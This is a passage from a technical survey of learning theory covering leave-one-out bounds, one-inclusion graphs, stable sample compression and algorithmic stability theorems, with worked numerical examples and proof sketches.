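where w′ is the shortest vector that also fits the new example, and D is the distance from the new input to the nearest weighted sum of the old inputs. For instance, if the only training input is (1, 0) with label 3, the learner returns w = (3, 0). On the new input (0, 1) with label 4 it predicts 0, a squared error of 16. The shortest vector that fits both is (3, 4). Its squared length is 25, against 9 for w, and the difference is 16. For several new examples at once, a similar formula gives an upper bound, which goes back to work on interpolation in 1959.

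If the data are i.i.d. and some vector w* fits every example, averaging this formula bounds the expected error after m examples by R² times the expected growth in ‖w‖² from m examples to m + 1. When we sum these bounds over m from 1 to n, the intermediate values of ‖w‖² cancel, and the total is at most R²‖w*‖². The expected error is therefore at most R²‖w*‖²/n for at least one training size m from 1 to n.

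We cannot use the deterministic results alone to predict error on new examples. The leave-one-out inequality covers only examples already in the data set, and the formula for new data requires their labels. To predict error on the next example, we must assume that it resembles the others in some way. Exchangeability, meaning that every order of the examples is equally likely, is enough for the bound on expected error. It is weaker than the i.i.d. assumption but still an assumption about the source of the data. Raginsky and Recht also acknowledge that some standard tools have no simple deterministic version. These include PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern models drawn at random from a distribution, and bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels.

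### The one-inclusion graph

Margins matter only for some kinds of classifier. The 1988 rule of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth covers any class of finite VC dimension d, provided some classifier in the class labels every example correctly. Given n labelled examples, the rule computes a separate prediction for each new input, as follows.

1. Ignore the labels, and list every way in which classifiers in the class can label the n + 1 inputs.
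2. Draw a graph with one vertex for each of these labelings, and join two labelings by an edge if they differ on exactly one input.
3. Give each edge a direction, so that at most d edges leave any vertex.
4. Now look at the n known labels. If only one labeling agrees with them, use it to predict the missing label. If two do, they differ only on the new input, so an edge joins them. Predict the label in the labeling that the edge points to.

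To count the leave-one-out mistakes, fix n + 1 examples and let v be their true labeling. The graph is the same whichever label is missing, so the learner makes a mistake on an example exactly when the corresponding edge leads away from v. At most d edges do, so the learner makes at most d mistakes, and its expected test error after training on n examples is at most d/(n + 1).

Thresholds on a line are a simple case. Each classifier predicts 0 below some cut-off and 1 above it, so d = 1. Four inputs in increasing order have five possible labelings, and the graph is a path:

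0000 → 0001 → 0011 → 0111 → 1111

With all edges pointing to the right, at most one edge leaves each vertex. In practice, this means that the learner predicts 1 whenever the new input lies between the highest known 0 and the lowest known 1. If the true labeling is 0011, the four leave-one-out predictions are:

| Input left out | Labelings that fit the rest | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
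| First | 0011 | 0 | correct |
| Second | 0011, 0111 | 1 | mistake |
| Third | 0001, 0011 | 1 | correct |
| Fourth | 0011 | 1 | correct |

For thresholds, then, the expected test error after three examples is at most 1/4.

For a general class, we must show that suitable directions exist. The main step is to prove, by adding one input at a time, that the graph has at most d times as many edges as vertices.

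1. Let V be the set of labelings. Delete the last input from each of them, and let V′ be the set of shortened labelings that result. Let V″ contain those members of V′ that can be completed with either a 0 or a 1. The size of V is then the size of V′ plus the size of V″.
2. V′ has VC dimension at most d. V″ has VC dimension at most d − 1, because if its members can label some inputs in every possible way, V can do the same for those inputs plus the last one.
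3. Each member of V″ gives one edge between labelings that differ on the last input. Any other edge of V becomes an edge of V′ when we delete the last input. Two edges can become the same edge of V′ only if both of its ends are in V″.
4. So V has at most as many edges as V′ and V″ together, plus one for each member of V″. If the claim holds for the shorter labelings, this is at most d|V′| + (d − 1)|V″| + |V″| = d|V|, where |V| is the size of V.

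Deleting labelings cannot raise the VC dimension, so the same limit applies to every subgraph. By a standard matching theorem, we can then assign each edge to one of its two endpoints so that no vertex receives more than d edges. We direct each edge away from the vertex it is assigned to.

Later work showed that no learner can improve on this bound in general, even in its constant factor. But the method takes a lot of computation, because the learner needs a new graph for every prediction, and a class with d = 10 may allow up to about 2.7 × 10²³ labelings of 1,000 inputs. The resulting prediction rule also may not belong to the class.

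### The logarithm in the bound for ERM

When some classifier in the class is perfect, the usual bound on ERM's test error is of order (d/n) ln(n/d). With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the logarithm multiplies d/n by 6.9. For some classes, a better proof cannot remove this factor, because ERM's error can be of this order.

The class of classifiers that label exactly one whole number 1 and all others 0 has d = 1. Suppose that the data are spread evenly over 190 numbers and that the number the true classifier labels 1 never occurs, so every label is 0. A training set of 1,000 examples misses at least one of the 190 numbers about 62% of the time. An ERM learner may then choose a classifier that labels a missed number 1, since that classifier has zero training error. Its test error is 1/190, or 0.53%, which is more than five times d/n.

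Empirical minimisation can have a high leave-one-out error. Take the class of functions that output 1 on at most one number and 0 on all others, and a sample of distinct inputs all labeled 0. After each deletion, the learner can choose the function that outputs 1 on the deleted number, so it can get every left-out example wrong. *Two Dimensions Govern Agnostic Multiclass Transductive Learning* (2026) likewise notes that empirical minimisation can have a constant leave-one-out error even when the class has only n members. The one-inclusion graph for the class of functions above is a star with the all-0 labeling at its centre. Pointing every edge towards the centre makes the learner predict 0 whenever the other examples allow both labels, which produces at most one leave-one-out mistake.

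### How a good average can hide bad training sets

Like the 1974 perceptron theorem, these bounds limit only the average test error over training sets. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) points out that Markov's inequality converts such a bound into a guarantee that holds for a single training set with probability at least 1 − δ, but multiplies it by 1/δ. The ideal guarantee would be of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n, which grows only logarithmically in 1/δ.

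In 2004 Warmuth conjectured that the one-inclusion learner always meets this standard. But the limit of d mistakes applies to each list of n + 1 examples, and a learner can stay within it even if its mistakes are concentrated on a few training sets.

For example, suppose the inputs are the integers from 1 to 101, each classifier labels at most one of them 1, and every true label is 0. The learner trains on 100 random examples. If it has seen a number labelled 1, it predicts 0 for all others. Otherwise, it adds up the distinct numbers it has seen and predicts 1 for every unseen number if the total is a multiple of 101, and 0 if it is not.

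This rule makes at most one leave-one-out mistake on any list. When all the labels are 0, the learner is wrong on a left-out number only if the remaining numbers add up to a multiple of 101, and for a given total only one number from 1 to 101 meets that condition. When the list contains a number with label 1, only that number can cause a mistake. The rule therefore corresponds to valid directions in the one-inclusion graph.

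Because 101 is prime, the total is a multiple of 101 for exactly one training set in 101. On those training sets the learner misclassifies every number it has not seen, which is about 37% of the inputs. On all the others it makes no mistakes. The error averaged over training sets is 0.37%, below the limit of 1/101, but there is a 1% chance of an error near 37%.

*The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022) refuted Warmuth's conjecture by directing the edges of one-inclusion graphs so that the learner does badly on a substantial set of training sets. At most d + 1 edges leave any vertex, so the average error is still close to the best possible.

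### Averaging over prefixes

A simple vote repairs the problem. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, train the one-inclusion learner on the first n/4 examples, then on the first n/4 + 1, and so on up to n − 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average test error of these predictors is at most

4.82 × (d + ln(2/δ)) / n

The proof runs through the data in both directions.

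1. For the predictor trained on the first t examples, example t + 1 is a test example. With high probability, the sum of the predictors' test errors is at most a constant times the number of mistakes they make on their next examples, plus a multiple of ln(1/δ).
2. To limit those mistakes, fix the n examples and treat only their order as random. Reading from the end, suppose we know which examples come after position t. Each of the other t examples is equally likely to be at position t. By the leave-one-out bound, the predictor trained on the rest of them gets it wrong with probability at most d/t.
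3. Adding d/t from n/4 to n gives about d × ln 4, or 1.39d, however large n is. If the sum began at t = 1, it would grow like d × ln n, which is why the method skips the first quarter.
4. The actual number of mistakes may exceed its expected value, but with high probability only by a constant factor and another multiple of ln(1/δ).

Step 2 requires a learner that ignores the order of its training examples.

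The final classifier takes a majority vote of the predictors. The vote is wrong only if at least half of them are wrong, so the constant doubles to 9.64. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the vote's error is at most 1.3% with 95% probability. Steve Hanneke reached the same rate in 2016 with a vote over ERM classifiers, but his constants were several orders of magnitude larger. In the example with 101 numbers, 75 predictors would vote and fewer than one would be bad on average, so the vote would almost never fail.

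The conversion works for any learner that ignores the order of its training examples and has a total leave-one-out loss of at most M, with M in place of d. For example, suppose the label is a number between 0 and 1 that never falls as the input rises, and the loss is the absolute error. A learner can predict each new label by copying the label of the nearest training input to its left, or predict 0 if there is none. Each leave-one-out loss is then the rise from one label to the next, and these rises add up to at most 1, so the conversion gives an error of order ln(1/δ)/n. Aden-Ali and colleagues show that the standard uniform-convergence bound for ERM on this problem shrinks only like 1/√n.

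### Stable sample compression

A single SVM does not need a vote, because its dependence on the data has more structure than a leave-one-out bound requires. The SVM is an example of sample compression, in which a learner selects at most k training examples from which it can reconstruct a classifier that labels the whole training set correctly. A compression scheme is stable if deleting any unselected example leaves the selection unchanged. The SVM selects its support vectors, and the perceptron selects the examples that cause updates.

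For the number-labelling class above, Bousquet and colleagues give a stable scheme with k = 1. If the data contain a number labelled 1, the scheme keeps that example. Otherwise, it keeps the largest number x and returns the classifier that labels only x + 1 as 1. This is also an ERM learner, but deleting any example other than the one it keeps does not change its classifier, so it avoids the logarithm.

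The expected test error of a stable scheme is at most k/(n + 1), by the same argument as for support vectors. The block argument that gave a high-probability bound for the perceptron also works for every stable scheme. In the version of Bousquet and colleagues, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error < 2(k ln 4 + ln(1/δ)) / (n − 2k)

For an SVM on inputs with ten coordinates, k = 11. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.37%, about three times the limit on the average error. Without stability, the proof must allow for every choice of 11 examples out of 10,000, and the limit rises to about 0.87%. Stability reduces this to choices of 11 blocks out of 22, a number that doesn't grow with n, so the log n factor disappears.

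This settled Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 question of whether the SVM achieves the best possible rate with high probability as well as on average. It was also the first proof that some learner that returns a hyperplane can do so. For some other classes, Bousquet and colleagues show that if a learner must return a member of the class, its error is sometimes larger than the best possible rate by the logarithmic factor. Whether this factor is needed depends on whether every set of labelled examples that no classifier in the class can fit contains a small subset that none can fit either. For hyperplanes in D dimensions, there is always such a subset with at most D + 2 examples.

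Hanneke and Kontorovich proved the corresponding result for margins, showing that with high probability the SVM's test error is at most of order (R²/γ² + ln(1/δ))/n. Applying the compression formula to the support vectors doesn't give this bound in general, because an SVM can have a large margin even when every example is a support vector.

They also extended stable compression to classifiers that make mistakes on the training set. For these classifiers, training and test error differ by at most order √((k + ln(1/δ))/n), a bound that general compression schemes cannot match. One application is a nearest-neighbour method that goes through the data and keeps an example only if it is farther than a set distance from all those kept so far. The method is stable because deleting an example it did not keep leaves the kept set unchanged.

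### More than two labels

With many possible labels, uniform convergence can fail even when learning is possible, and two ERM learners for the same class can need very different amounts of data, but leave-one-out arguments still work. If k labelings agree on all inputs except one, a "hyperedge" joins all k, and the learner predicts by picking one of them. The number of leave-one-out mistakes depends on the density of the resulting hypergraph, where a hyperedge joining k labelings counts as k − 1 edges.

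In 2014 Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that the density is at most a constant times a quantity now called the DS dimension. It is the largest number of inputs for which there is a finite set of labelings such that, for every labeling in the set and every input, another labeling in the set differs from it only on that input. With two labels, only the set of all possible labelings has this property, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension.

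Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, proved the conjecture with a constant of 1. The proof builds on an algebraic description of such classes that Hanneke and colleagues found earlier that year. Combined with the prefix vote, this result implies that 9.64 × (d + ln(2/δ))/ε examples are enough for a test error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, where d is now the DS dimension. The best previous bound in terms of the DS dimension grew like d^1.5. A lower bound from 2024 shows that the new rate is optimal up to the constant, for any number of labels.

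### When no classifier is perfect

If no classifier in the class labels all the data correctly, the true labeling may not be a vertex of the one-inclusion graph. We can fix this by including all 2ⁿ labelings of the n examples as vertices, which makes the graph an n-dimensional cube. Each vertex has n edges, so however we direct them, a vertex has n/2 outgoing edges on average. The learner therefore does no better than guessing on average over all labelings, but it can still do well on labelings close to one that the class allows, if few edges leave those vertices.

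Philip Long used this idea in 1998 to construct a learner whose leave-one-out error is at most 15(L + d/n), where L is the error rate of the best classifier in the class on the same data. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* directs the cube's edges to remove the factor of 15 from L, then converts the result into a high-probability bound. In exchange, the other term rises from order d/n to order √(d/n). *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) obtains a similar leave-one-out bound without a graph, for classes whose members may leave some inputs unlabelled.

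Which kind of bound is smaller depends on L. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, Long's bound is 1.5% if L is zero and 16.5% if L is 1%. The other kind of bound, if its unstated constant is taken as 1, is 3.2% when L is zero and 4.2% when L is 1%.

Qian and Xu (2026), in *Multiplicative Oracle Inequalities for Transductive Learning via Level-Set Aggregation*, prove a bound like Long's with a method that also works beyond classification. To predict the label of a left-out example, their learner takes a vote among all the classifiers that make at most t more mistakes than the best one on the remaining examples. It repeats this for many values of the tolerance t and returns the median prediction. The argument has four steps.

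1. Let Hₜ be the set of classifiers within t mistakes of the best on all n examples. Deleting one example changes each classifier's count by at most one. The set that votes therefore contains all of Hₜ₋₁ and lies inside Hₜ₊₁.
2. Suppose that Hₜ₊₁ is at most twice as large as Hₜ₋₁. When the vote is wrong on an example, at least half the voters are wrong on it, and these make up at least a quarter of Hₜ₊₁. But each member of Hₜ₊₁ makes at most nL + t + 1 mistakes in total. The vote can therefore be wrong on at most 4(nL + t + 1) of the n examples.
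3. The size condition in step 2 fails for some tolerances. It cannot fail often, because a class of VC dimension d allows at most (en/d)ᵈ labelings of n inputs, where e is about 2.718, and this limits how many times the sets can double in size. Of the tolerances from 1 to 24d ln n, at least three quarters satisfy the condition.
4. The learner cannot tell which tolerances these are, because the condition depends on the missing label. But if the median is wrong, at least half the votes are wrong, so at least a quarter of the votes are both wrong and taken at a tolerance that satisfies the condition. This multiplies the limit in step 2 by at most four.

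The leave-one-out error is therefore at most 16L + 400d ln(n)/n. The constants are too large for most practical purposes. With d = 1 and a perfect classifier, 10,000 examples give a bound of 37%, compared with 0.01% for the one-inclusion graph. With a million examples and L = 1%, the bound is 16.6%, and Long's bound is 15%.

The method's advantage is that it needs little more than a limit on how fast the sets Hₜ grow. For a finite class of M models, Qian and Xu replace the vote with an average and obtain a bound of 8L + 104 ln(M)/n, where L is now the lowest average loss in the class. This bound holds for any convex loss between 0 and 1 that increases with the distance between prediction and label. Qian and Xu prove similar bounds for estimating probability densities and for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of each label.

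## Definitions of stability and the guarantee each one gives

The bounds for perceptrons, support vector machines and one-inclusion graphs all rest on a proof that the learner can misclassify only a few left-out examples. Most learners have no such proof. We can still compute their leave-one-out error, but it may be far from the test error, as it sometimes is for the majority-label learner. In the late 1970s Rogers, Wagner and Luc Devroye showed that the estimate is reliable if deleting an example rarely changes a prediction.

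### Nearest neighbours

They applied the condition to the k-nearest-neighbour rule, whose VC dimension is infinite. With k = 1, the training error of this rule is useless as an estimate. It is always zero, because each training input is its own nearest neighbour and the rule returns its stored label. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong at random, and that nearby inputs otherwise share a label. The rule errs on a new example when exactly one of two labels is wrong, the new example's or its neighbour's, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The leave-one-out error also averages about 18%, because the rule predicts the label of each left-out example from the nearest remaining one.

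Each of the n training examples is equally likely to be among the k nearest to a new input, so deleting one changes the prediction with probability at most k/n.

This low sensitivity makes the leave-one-out losses nearly uncorrelated. Take two examples, i and j. For a model trained without either of them, they are two independent test examples. Putting one of them back rarely changes the prediction for the other, so the actual leave-one-out losses on i and j behave almost like independent test losses, and their average has a small variance. Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, quote the theorem that Devroye and Wagner derived from this. If h is the probability that deleting one example changes the prediction on a new input, then with probability at least 1 − δ the leave-one-out error and the test error differ by at most

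√((1/(2n) + 3h) / δ)

With k = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.084. A leave-one-out error of 18% then puts the test error between about 10% and 26%, even though the class of possible models has unlimited complexity.

The bound gets worse as k grows. Devroye and Wagner showed that h is at most (4/n)√(k/2π). For k = 100 this limit is 0.0016, and the margin rises to 0.31. Bousquet and Elisseeff call this counterintuitive, since a vote among many neighbours should be less sensitive to noise. Devroye and Wagner also proved bounds that do not depend on k, using an argument specific to this kind of rule.

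### Four definitions

Kearns and Ron called Devroye and Wagner's condition "hypothesis stability". It is one of several definitions of stability, which differ in where they measure the change and whether they average or maximise it.

| Stability | What must be small | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| On-average | The average rise in loss on a training example when a fresh one replaces it | The expected gap between test and training error is small |
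| Error | The change in test error when we delete one example, for most training sets | Leave-one-out error is close to test error, but only under further conditions |
| Hypothesis | The expected size of the change in loss on a fresh example when we delete one example | Leave-one-out error is close to test error, within a margin that grows like 1/√δ |
| Uniform | The largest change in loss from deleting one example, over all training sets and all test examples | Training error and leave-one-out error are both close to test error, within a margin that grows only like √ln(1/δ) |

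The definition of on-average stability comes directly from the exchange identity. Uniform stability implies on-average, hypothesis and error stability. Hypothesis stability implies error stability, because the test error is an average of losses and cannot change by more than the average size of the changes in those losses.

Hypothesis stability does not imply on-average stability, so on-average stability does not belong at the bottom of this order. In the noisy-label example, the nearest-neighbour rule is hypothesis stable, with h at most 1/n, but its expected gap is 18 percentage points. Hypothesis stability measures the change on fresh examples, whereas the gap depends on the change on the training example. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore add a pointwise version, which measures the expected size of the change on the deleted example. If a learner satisfies both versions, its training error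 has a guarantee of the same form as Devroye and Wagner's.

A learner can be error-stable without learning anything. In *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, Kutin and Niyogi (2013) describe a rule that predicts the stored label within a tiny distance of each training input and 1 everywhere else. Replacing one example affects the rule's predictions only in a tiny region, so its test error hardly changes. Its training error is zero, but its test error is close to the fraction of examples whose label is not 1.

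### Leave-one-out error for ERM

Kearns and Ron introduced error stability because they wanted a guarantee for learners that choose from a class of finite VC dimension d, and hypothesis stability was too strong a requirement for them. Suppose the best classifier in the class has a test error of 20%, another has 20.1%, and they make their mistakes on different inputs. An ERM learner may pick the second on a small sample and switch to the first when one more example is added. Its predictions then change on about 40% of inputs, but its test error changes by only 0.1 percentage points.

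Kearns and Ron wanted to prove what they call a sanity check, that leave-one-out error is not much worse than training error as an estimate of test error. They proved this for empirical risk minimization (ERM).

1. Any example that the learner gets wrong in training is also a leave-one-out mistake. Suppose instead that the model trained without the example gets it right. That model makes no more mistakes on the remaining examples than the original one does, and it gets the left-out example right, so it has fewer training mistakes in total. ERM would have chosen it in the first place.
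2. The leave-one-out error is therefore at least the training error. By uniform convergence, the training error is unlikely to be below the test error by much more than √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors.
3. The expected leave-one-out error equals the expected test error after n − 1 examples. Error stability, which uniform convergence also supplies for ERM, makes this close to the test error after n.
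4. An estimate that is right on average and rarely far too low cannot often be far too high.

The resulting margin is 8√((d + 1)(ln(9n/d) + 2)/n)/δ. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the margin falls below 1 at about five million examples and reaches 0.08 at a billion. The theorem is useful mainly because it rules out an arbitrarily bad leave-one-out estimate.

Kearns and Ron also showed that no general theorem could replace 1/δ with ln(1/δ). Their counterexample is a learner that predicts the majority label when the labels are coin flips. It works because the probability of an even split shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

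The dependence on d is also unavoidable in the worst case. Consider classifiers on the interval from 0 to 1 that start with label 0 and switch labels at most d times, and let the true classifier have d evenly spaced switches. When n is even, the learner returns the true classifier if it fits the data. When n is odd, it returns the classifier that fits the data with every switch as far to the left as possible. Both choices have zero training error. For even n, the test error is zero, but every leave-one-out run trains on an odd number of examples. If the left-out example is the last one before a switch, the learner moves that switch too far to the left and gets the example wrong. There is one such example per switch, so the leave-one-out error is d/n. Kearns and Ron's upper bound is of order √(d/n), which does not match this d/n. Their version of the example includes two special inputs on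 which the learner only nearly minimises training error. Without them, it is an exact ERM learner.

A second construction shows that error stability is not enough without the other conditions. The inputs are N numbers arranged in a circle, with N even, and each classifier labels half the circle 1 and the other half 0. If the true label is always 0, every classifier has a test error of exactly one half, so every learner is perfectly error stable. Suppose the learner adds up its training inputs to get a total t, and labels x as 1 if t + x, counted around the circle, falls in the first half. Leaving out an input x lowers the total by x, and testing on x adds it back, so every left-out example gets the same label. The leave-one-out error is therefore either 0 or 1, while the test error is one half.

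Kearns and Ron also state a converse, that leave-one-out error cannot be reliable without error stability. This clearly holds when deleting an example changes the test error on average, because leave-one-out error estimates the error after training on n − 1 examples. Their proof does not cover the case where increases and decreases in test error cancel.

### Classifiers that answer only yes or no

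Uniform stability gives the best guarantee, but under the 0–1 loss no useful deterministic learner has it. The loss on any example is either 0 or 1, so it cannot change by an amount between 0 and 1. If replacing one training example always changes the loss by less than 1, it therefore never changes a prediction. We can turn any training set into any other of the same size by replacing one example at a time, so such a learner returns the same classifier for all of them.

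Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid the problem by computing the loss from the score whose sign gives the classifier's answer. Their loss is 1 when the sign is wrong, and falls linearly to 0 as a score of the correct sign grows to a chosen margin γ. If deleting an example changes every score by at most β, the loss changes by at most β/γ. This loss is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, so a bound on it also bounds the fraction of mistakes.

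Kutin and Niyogi (2002) keep the 0–1 loss and allow exceptions. Their first definition requires that replacing one training example change the loss only slightly on every test example, except for a fraction δ of training sets and replacements. ERM over a finite class satisfies this if one classifier is strictly the best. A replacement can change which classifier ERM picks only if the training set is close to a tie, and the probability of such a training set falls exponentially with n.

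This first definition still excludes some simple learners, such as a threshold learner that places its cut-off between the highest input labelled 0 and the lowest input labelled 1, at a position that depends on the average of all the inputs. Replacing any example moves the cut-off slightly, which changes the prediction for some input, so the largest change in loss is 1 on almost every training set. Kutin and Niyogi's second definition, training stability, does not count changes at inputs outside the two training sets. It requires that, with rare exceptions, the loss on the incoming example and the average loss on the n − 1 shared examples both change little.

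They prove that if these changes are at most λ/n and the exceptions have a probability that falls exponentially with n, then for large n

probability that the gap exceeds τ ≤ 4 exp(−τ²n / (1440(λ + 1)²))

for a range of τ that includes values of order 1/√n. With λ = 1 and a failure probability of 5%, the limit on the gap is 0.16 for a million examples and above 1 for 10,000. The requirement on the exceptions is also strict. When some classifier in the class is perfect, an ERM learner gets the incoming example right after training on it, so the loss on that example changes exactly when the old model was wrong. The probability of an exception is then the expected test error. For the threshold learner with evenly spread inputs, this falls only like 1/n, so the theorem in this form does not apply to it.

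### Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem

For a learner with uniform stability β and losses between 0 and 1, Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ training error + 2β + (4nβ + 1)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The proof applies McDiarmid's inequality to the generalisation gap. This inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to other functions of independent inputs. If replacing any one of the n inputs changes the function by at most c, then with probability at least 1 − δ the function exceeds its expected value by at most c√(n ln(1/δ)/2).

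1. Replacing an example amounts to deleting one and adding another, so it changes the loss on any test example by at most 2β. The test error therefore changes by at most 2β.
2. In the training error, the losses on the n − 1 shared examples also change by at most 2β each. The replaced example's own term can change by up to 1, but it counts for only 1/n of the average. The training error changes by at most 2β + 1/n.
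3. The gap therefore changes by at most c = 4β + 1/n, and McDiarmid's inequality gives the last term of the theorem.
4. By the exchange identity, the expected gap is at most 2β.

A similar bound holds with the leave-one-out error in place of the training error. For a uniformly stable learner, each leave-one-out loss is within β of the corresponding training loss, so the two errors differ by at most β. A learner that fits noisy labels perfectly, as the nearest-neighbour rule does, therefore cannot have a small β.

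With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and β = 1/n, the theorem limits the gap to about 0.06. If the model ignored the data, β would be 0 and the limit would be 0.012, as in Hoeffding's inequality. With β = 1/√n = 0.01, the limit is about 4.9, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. If β stays equal to 1/√n as n grows, more data doesn't help, because nβ/√n remains 1.

One version of the nearest-neighbour rule outputs the fraction of the k nearest neighbours that have label 1. Deleting or replacing one example changes at most one of the k votes, so β is at most 1/k when the loss is the distance between this fraction and the true label. (Bousquet and Elisseeff write that the real-valued rule has only trivial uniform stability, but this is true only for k = 1.) With k = 100 and n = 10,000, no single example can move any prediction by more than 0.01. The expected gap is also at most 0.01,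 because the 1/k bound covers replacing an example as well as deleting one, but the theorem gives no guarantee for an individual training set.

### Removing the factor of √n

Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák made the first improvements. In 2018, with techniques from differential privacy, they replaced the stability term with one of order √(β ln(1/δ)). For β = 1/√n this goes to zero, though only like n^(−1/4). In 2019 they reduced the term to β multiplied by logarithmic factors. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, shortened the proof and removed one of the logarithms. Their bound on the gap is of order

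β × ln n × ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

The improvement is possible because the errors made on different training examples are almost uncorrelated, a property not used in McDiarmid's inequality. Let β′ be the largest change in loss from replacing one example, which is at most 2β.

1. Replace training example zᵢ with a fresh one and retrain. Let gᵢ be the new model's test error minus its loss on zᵢ, averaged over the choice of the fresh example. The replacement changes both terms by at most β′, so the gap is within 2β′ of the average of g₁ to gₙ.
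2. The model in gᵢ has not seen zᵢ, so zᵢ is a test example for it. If we hold the other examples fixed and average over zᵢ, the result is zero.
3. Replacing a different example zⱼ changes gᵢ by at most 2β′.
4. In the expected value of gᵢgⱼ, any part of gᵢ that does not depend on zⱼ contributes nothing, because gⱼ averages to zero over zⱼ. The same holds with i and j exchanged. Only the changes in step 3 are left, so the expected product is at most (2β′)² = 4β′².

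The average of the gᵢ therefore has a mean square of at most 4β′² + 1/n. The 1/n comes from the n products of a term with itself. For the vote among 100 neighbours, β′ = 0.01, and the root mean square of the gap is at most 0.02 + √(0.0004 + 0.0001) = 0.042. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap is then below 0.19 with 95% probability, whereas the 2002 theorem gave 4.9. Bousquet and colleagues point out that the theorem's proof would give the same bound if the dependent parts of all n terms were copies of a single random variable.

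Chebyshev's inequality gives a limit that grows like 1/√δ. To get ln(1/δ) instead, Bousquet and colleagues group the examples into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on up to the whole training set, which takes about log₂ n levels. At each level they average every gᵢ over the other examples in its block, and study how much these averages change when the blocks double in size.

1. Moving from blocks of size b to blocks of size 2b averages gᵢ over b further examples. Each of these can change gᵢ by at most 2β′, and by McDiarmid's inequality their combined effect is of order β′√b.
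2. If we fix everything outside a block of size b, the changes for its b members are independent and average to zero. Their sum is therefore of order √b × β′√b = β′b.
3. There are n/b blocks, so each level contributes at most order β′n to the sum of the gᵢ, whatever the block size.
4. After the last level, each gᵢ depends only on its own zᵢ. These are n independent terms, and their sum is of order √n.

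Adding up the levels and dividing by n gives β′ log₂ n + 1/√n. The factor ln n in the bound comes from the number of levels, and the factors of ln(1/δ) come from tracking the probabilities.

### How much further the bound could improve

Bousquet and colleagues also found functions with the properties in steps 2 and 3 of the correlation argument whose sum is as large as their bound allows, apart from the ln n. These functions did not come from a learner. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, constructed a learner whose gap is at least

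β′/4 + 1/(32√n)

with probability at least 3/64. Each input in their example has an exact opposite, the correct output is the input itself, and there are so many opposite pairs that a training set often contains no pair twice. When the learner has seen one member of a pair, it shifts its prediction for both members slightly towards the one it saw. This lowers the loss on every training example. On new data it helps with one member of the pair as much as it hurts with the other, so the test error stays the same. The second term arises because half the pairs have twice the length and so twice the loss, and a training set often contains too many of the short ones.

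This left the logarithm and the dependence on δ. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, settled both in November 2026. They handle all pairs of examples together instead of level by level, which removes the ln n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

84β′L + 2√(vL/n) + 4L/n

where L = ln(1/δ) + 2 and v is the variance of the model's loss on fresh examples. They also construct, for every n and β′, a learner whose gap is at least 1/256 of β′p + √(p/n), or of 1 if that is smaller, with probability at least e^(−p) for every p ≥ 1. So the best possible bound for uniformly stable learners is now known up to a constant factor.

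The new bound has a large constant. With β′ = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, it is 4.2 for n = 10,000, where Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.19. Its advantage appears with more data. For n = 100 million, it is 0.042, while the 2002 bound with β = 1/√n is still 4.9.

### Gradients

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen prove their theorem for vectors as well as numbers, so it also applies to gradients. The gradient of the loss lists its slope in each model parameter. When the loss is not convex, an optimiser may only find parameters at which the average gradient over the training set is close to zero. The expected gradient on fresh data may still be large, for the same reason that test error can be high when training error is low. We can bound the difference between the two gradients by measuring how much replacing one training example changes the gradient on any test example.

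In 2024 Jun Fan and Yunwen Lei proved a bound of this kind with a factor of ln n and asked whether that factor was necessary. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen show that it is not. Their bound has the same three terms as the one for losses, except that β′ is now the sensitivity of the gradient, v is the gradient's variance, and the last term is multiplied by the largest possible length of a gradient. The bound does not include the number of parameters.

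The bound can also use a different sensitivity for each position in the training list, which matters for learners that depend on the order of their examples. It then depends on the root mean square of these sensitivities instead of the largest one. If 1% of positions have a sensitivity of 0.1 and the rest have 0.001, the root mean square is about 0.01, a tenth of the maximum.

Many training methods make random choices, and one unlucky choice can make a method very sensitive to a single example. For these methods, the theorem requires only that the mean square of the change be small when both runs use the same random choices. It then bounds the root mean square of the gradient difference over those choices, with high probability over training sets.

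For some problems, a small gradient also implies a low test error. If the test error exceeds its best achievable value by at most a constant times the squared length of the expected gradient, squaring the gradient bound can give an excess of order 1/n². This requires the sensitivity, the training gradient and the variance of the gradients at the best parameters all to be at most of order 1/n. With noisier data, a rate of 1/n² is not possible in general, even for smooth, strongly convex losses and exact ERM.

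## Regularised and averaged learners, and whether learning requires stability

Uniform stability guarantees that training error is close to test error, but an ERM learner often lacks it. Regularisation and bagging are two general methods for making a learner less sensitive to single examples. Regularisation minimises the training error plus a penalty for large weights, and bagging averages the predictions of many models trained on random subsets of the data.

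### The stability of a regularised learner

A regularised learner returns the weight vector w that minimises

F(w) = average training loss of w + λ‖w‖²

where the regularisation weight λ is a positive number. Suppose that the loss on each example is convex in w, which means that its graph never rises above a straight line joining two of its points. Suppose also that moving w by a distance D changes the loss by at most GD. The hinge loss meets both conditions, with G equal to the length of the longest input. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that every such learner is uniformly stable.

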